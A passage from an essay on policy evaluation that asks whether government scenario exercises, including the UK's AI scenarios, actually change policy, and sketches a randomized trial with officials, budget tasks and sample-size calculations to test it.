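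Scenarios can become part of ordinary policymaking, as they have in the Netherlands. *Using scenarios for environmental, nature and spatial planning policy* (2019), from the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL, reports that several public bodies there publish scenario studies regularly and that officials use such studies in policies on national water management and nature conservation. Regular publication probably helps, because a ministry can plan its work around the next set. But water managers have good models of rivers and rainfall, and the use of scenarios in a policy does not prove that they improved it.

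### What is known about the AI exercises

The Government Office for Science reports that its first AI scenarios "have been used widely across government" and are in regular demand. In the foreword to the second set, Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, writes that officials have used them to stress-test policies and explore the effects of AI. Neither the foreword nor the introduction names a policy, budget or plan that changed as a result.

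A team that "used" scenarios could have discussed them for an afternoon or redesigned a law. The health department's adaptation is a documented case of serious use, but it stopped short of changing a policy. The OECD's scenarios traceably influenced the *International AI Safety Report*, but that is also an advisory document.

An evaluator trying to show that a scenario influenced a policy would need the plan from before the exercise, the plan from after it, and the officials' reason for each change. Without the earlier plan, the evaluator could not tell whether officials were citing the scenario to justify something they had already decided. To show that the change was beneficial, the evaluator would also have to estimate how the original plan would have fared.

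British departments could produce much of this record themselves. According to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), the office recommends six actions to departments. It advises officials to ask how they would meet their objectives in each scenario, what they would monitor to tell which future was approaching, and where their plan would fail. It also advises them to identify changes that recur across the scenarios, and to separate those they can make now from those that depend on other people.

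Suppose an employment department records in January that its retraining plan would run out of places in the Transformation Economy scenario. In March it pays colleges to keep extra places in reserve, citing that finding. An auditor could trace the spending back to the scenario and later check whether anyone needed the extra places.

Evidence about readers of AI scenarios is mostly anecdotal. The British public workshops and the misreadings of *AI 2027* suggest that people can take away something the writers did not fully intend. Neither was an experiment, so nobody can tell how much of this the scenarios themselves caused.

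### A trial that governments could run

A trial would have to compare officials who receive scenarios, forecasts, both or neither. *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Mayer, Fischbach and colleagues, 2017) provides a model for part of the design. Participants used a computer tool to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery with several objectives, and the tool presented the uncertainty either as scenarios or as forecasts. A trial on AI could randomly assign officials to the four groups and give each group about the same amount to read, so that extra study time could not explain the results.

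| Group | Material |
|---|---|
| Background only | Facts about AI today and its recent progress |
| Scenarios | The same facts, with several scenarios and no odds |
| Forecasts | The same facts, with probabilities and the spread of expert opinion |
| Both | The same facts, with shorter scenarios and forecasts linked to them |

Each official would first divide an invented budget among measures such as cyber defence, retraining and a reserve fund, then read the material and divide it again. Researchers would calculate how each plan performed across many futures, including some that resembled none of the scenarios, so that officials who had read the scenarios would not have an unfair advantage. Researchers from different camps should agree on the costs and benefits beforehand, since a designer who set a low cost for early preparation would favour whichever group worried most.

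The officials would also give probabilities and ranges for about 40 developments whose outcomes will be known within a year, such as test scores and the share of firms using AI agents. This would show whether scenarios made their ranges more accurate or merely wider. The questions should cover several subjects, because a single surprise in AI could affect many answers at once and make one group seem more accurate by luck. Another pair of questions could test for the conjunction fallacy by asking half of each group how likely an AI accident is, and the other half how likely an AI accident caused by a race between states is.

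After three months, every participant would receive the same new evidence and could revise the budget. If the officials with scenarios revised it more sensibly, they would have gained a benefit that a single test on the first day would not detect.

The number of officials needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose half of the background group chooses a plan that performs acceptably in most futures, and researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 65 per cent in another group. With the usual 5 per cent limit on false alarms, the standard approximation for the size of each group is:

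n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.50 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.35] / (0.65 − 0.50)² ≈ 167

Four groups would need about 670 officials, which is feasible if several governments take part online. If scenarios succeed 60 per cent of the time and a combined method succeeds 65 per cent of the time, detecting the difference would take nearly 1,500 people in each group. A trial of realistic size could therefore show whether scenarios help a good deal, but might not show whether adding forecasts makes them slightly better.

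An online exercise cannot show what happens inside a ministry, so a second stage could use workshops that foresight bodies already run. If 40 policy teams asked for a workshop, the organisers could draw lots to decide which 20 went first. All 40 would submit their current plans at the start and again three months later, before the second 20 attended. Independent reviewers who did not know which teams had attended would then judge what had changed in the plans and whether the reasons for the changes were sound.

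With 20 teams in each group, researchers could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise from 30 to 70 per cent in the share of teams that changed their plans. They could detect smaller effects by combining results from several countries, if each country used the same questions and kept the original plans.
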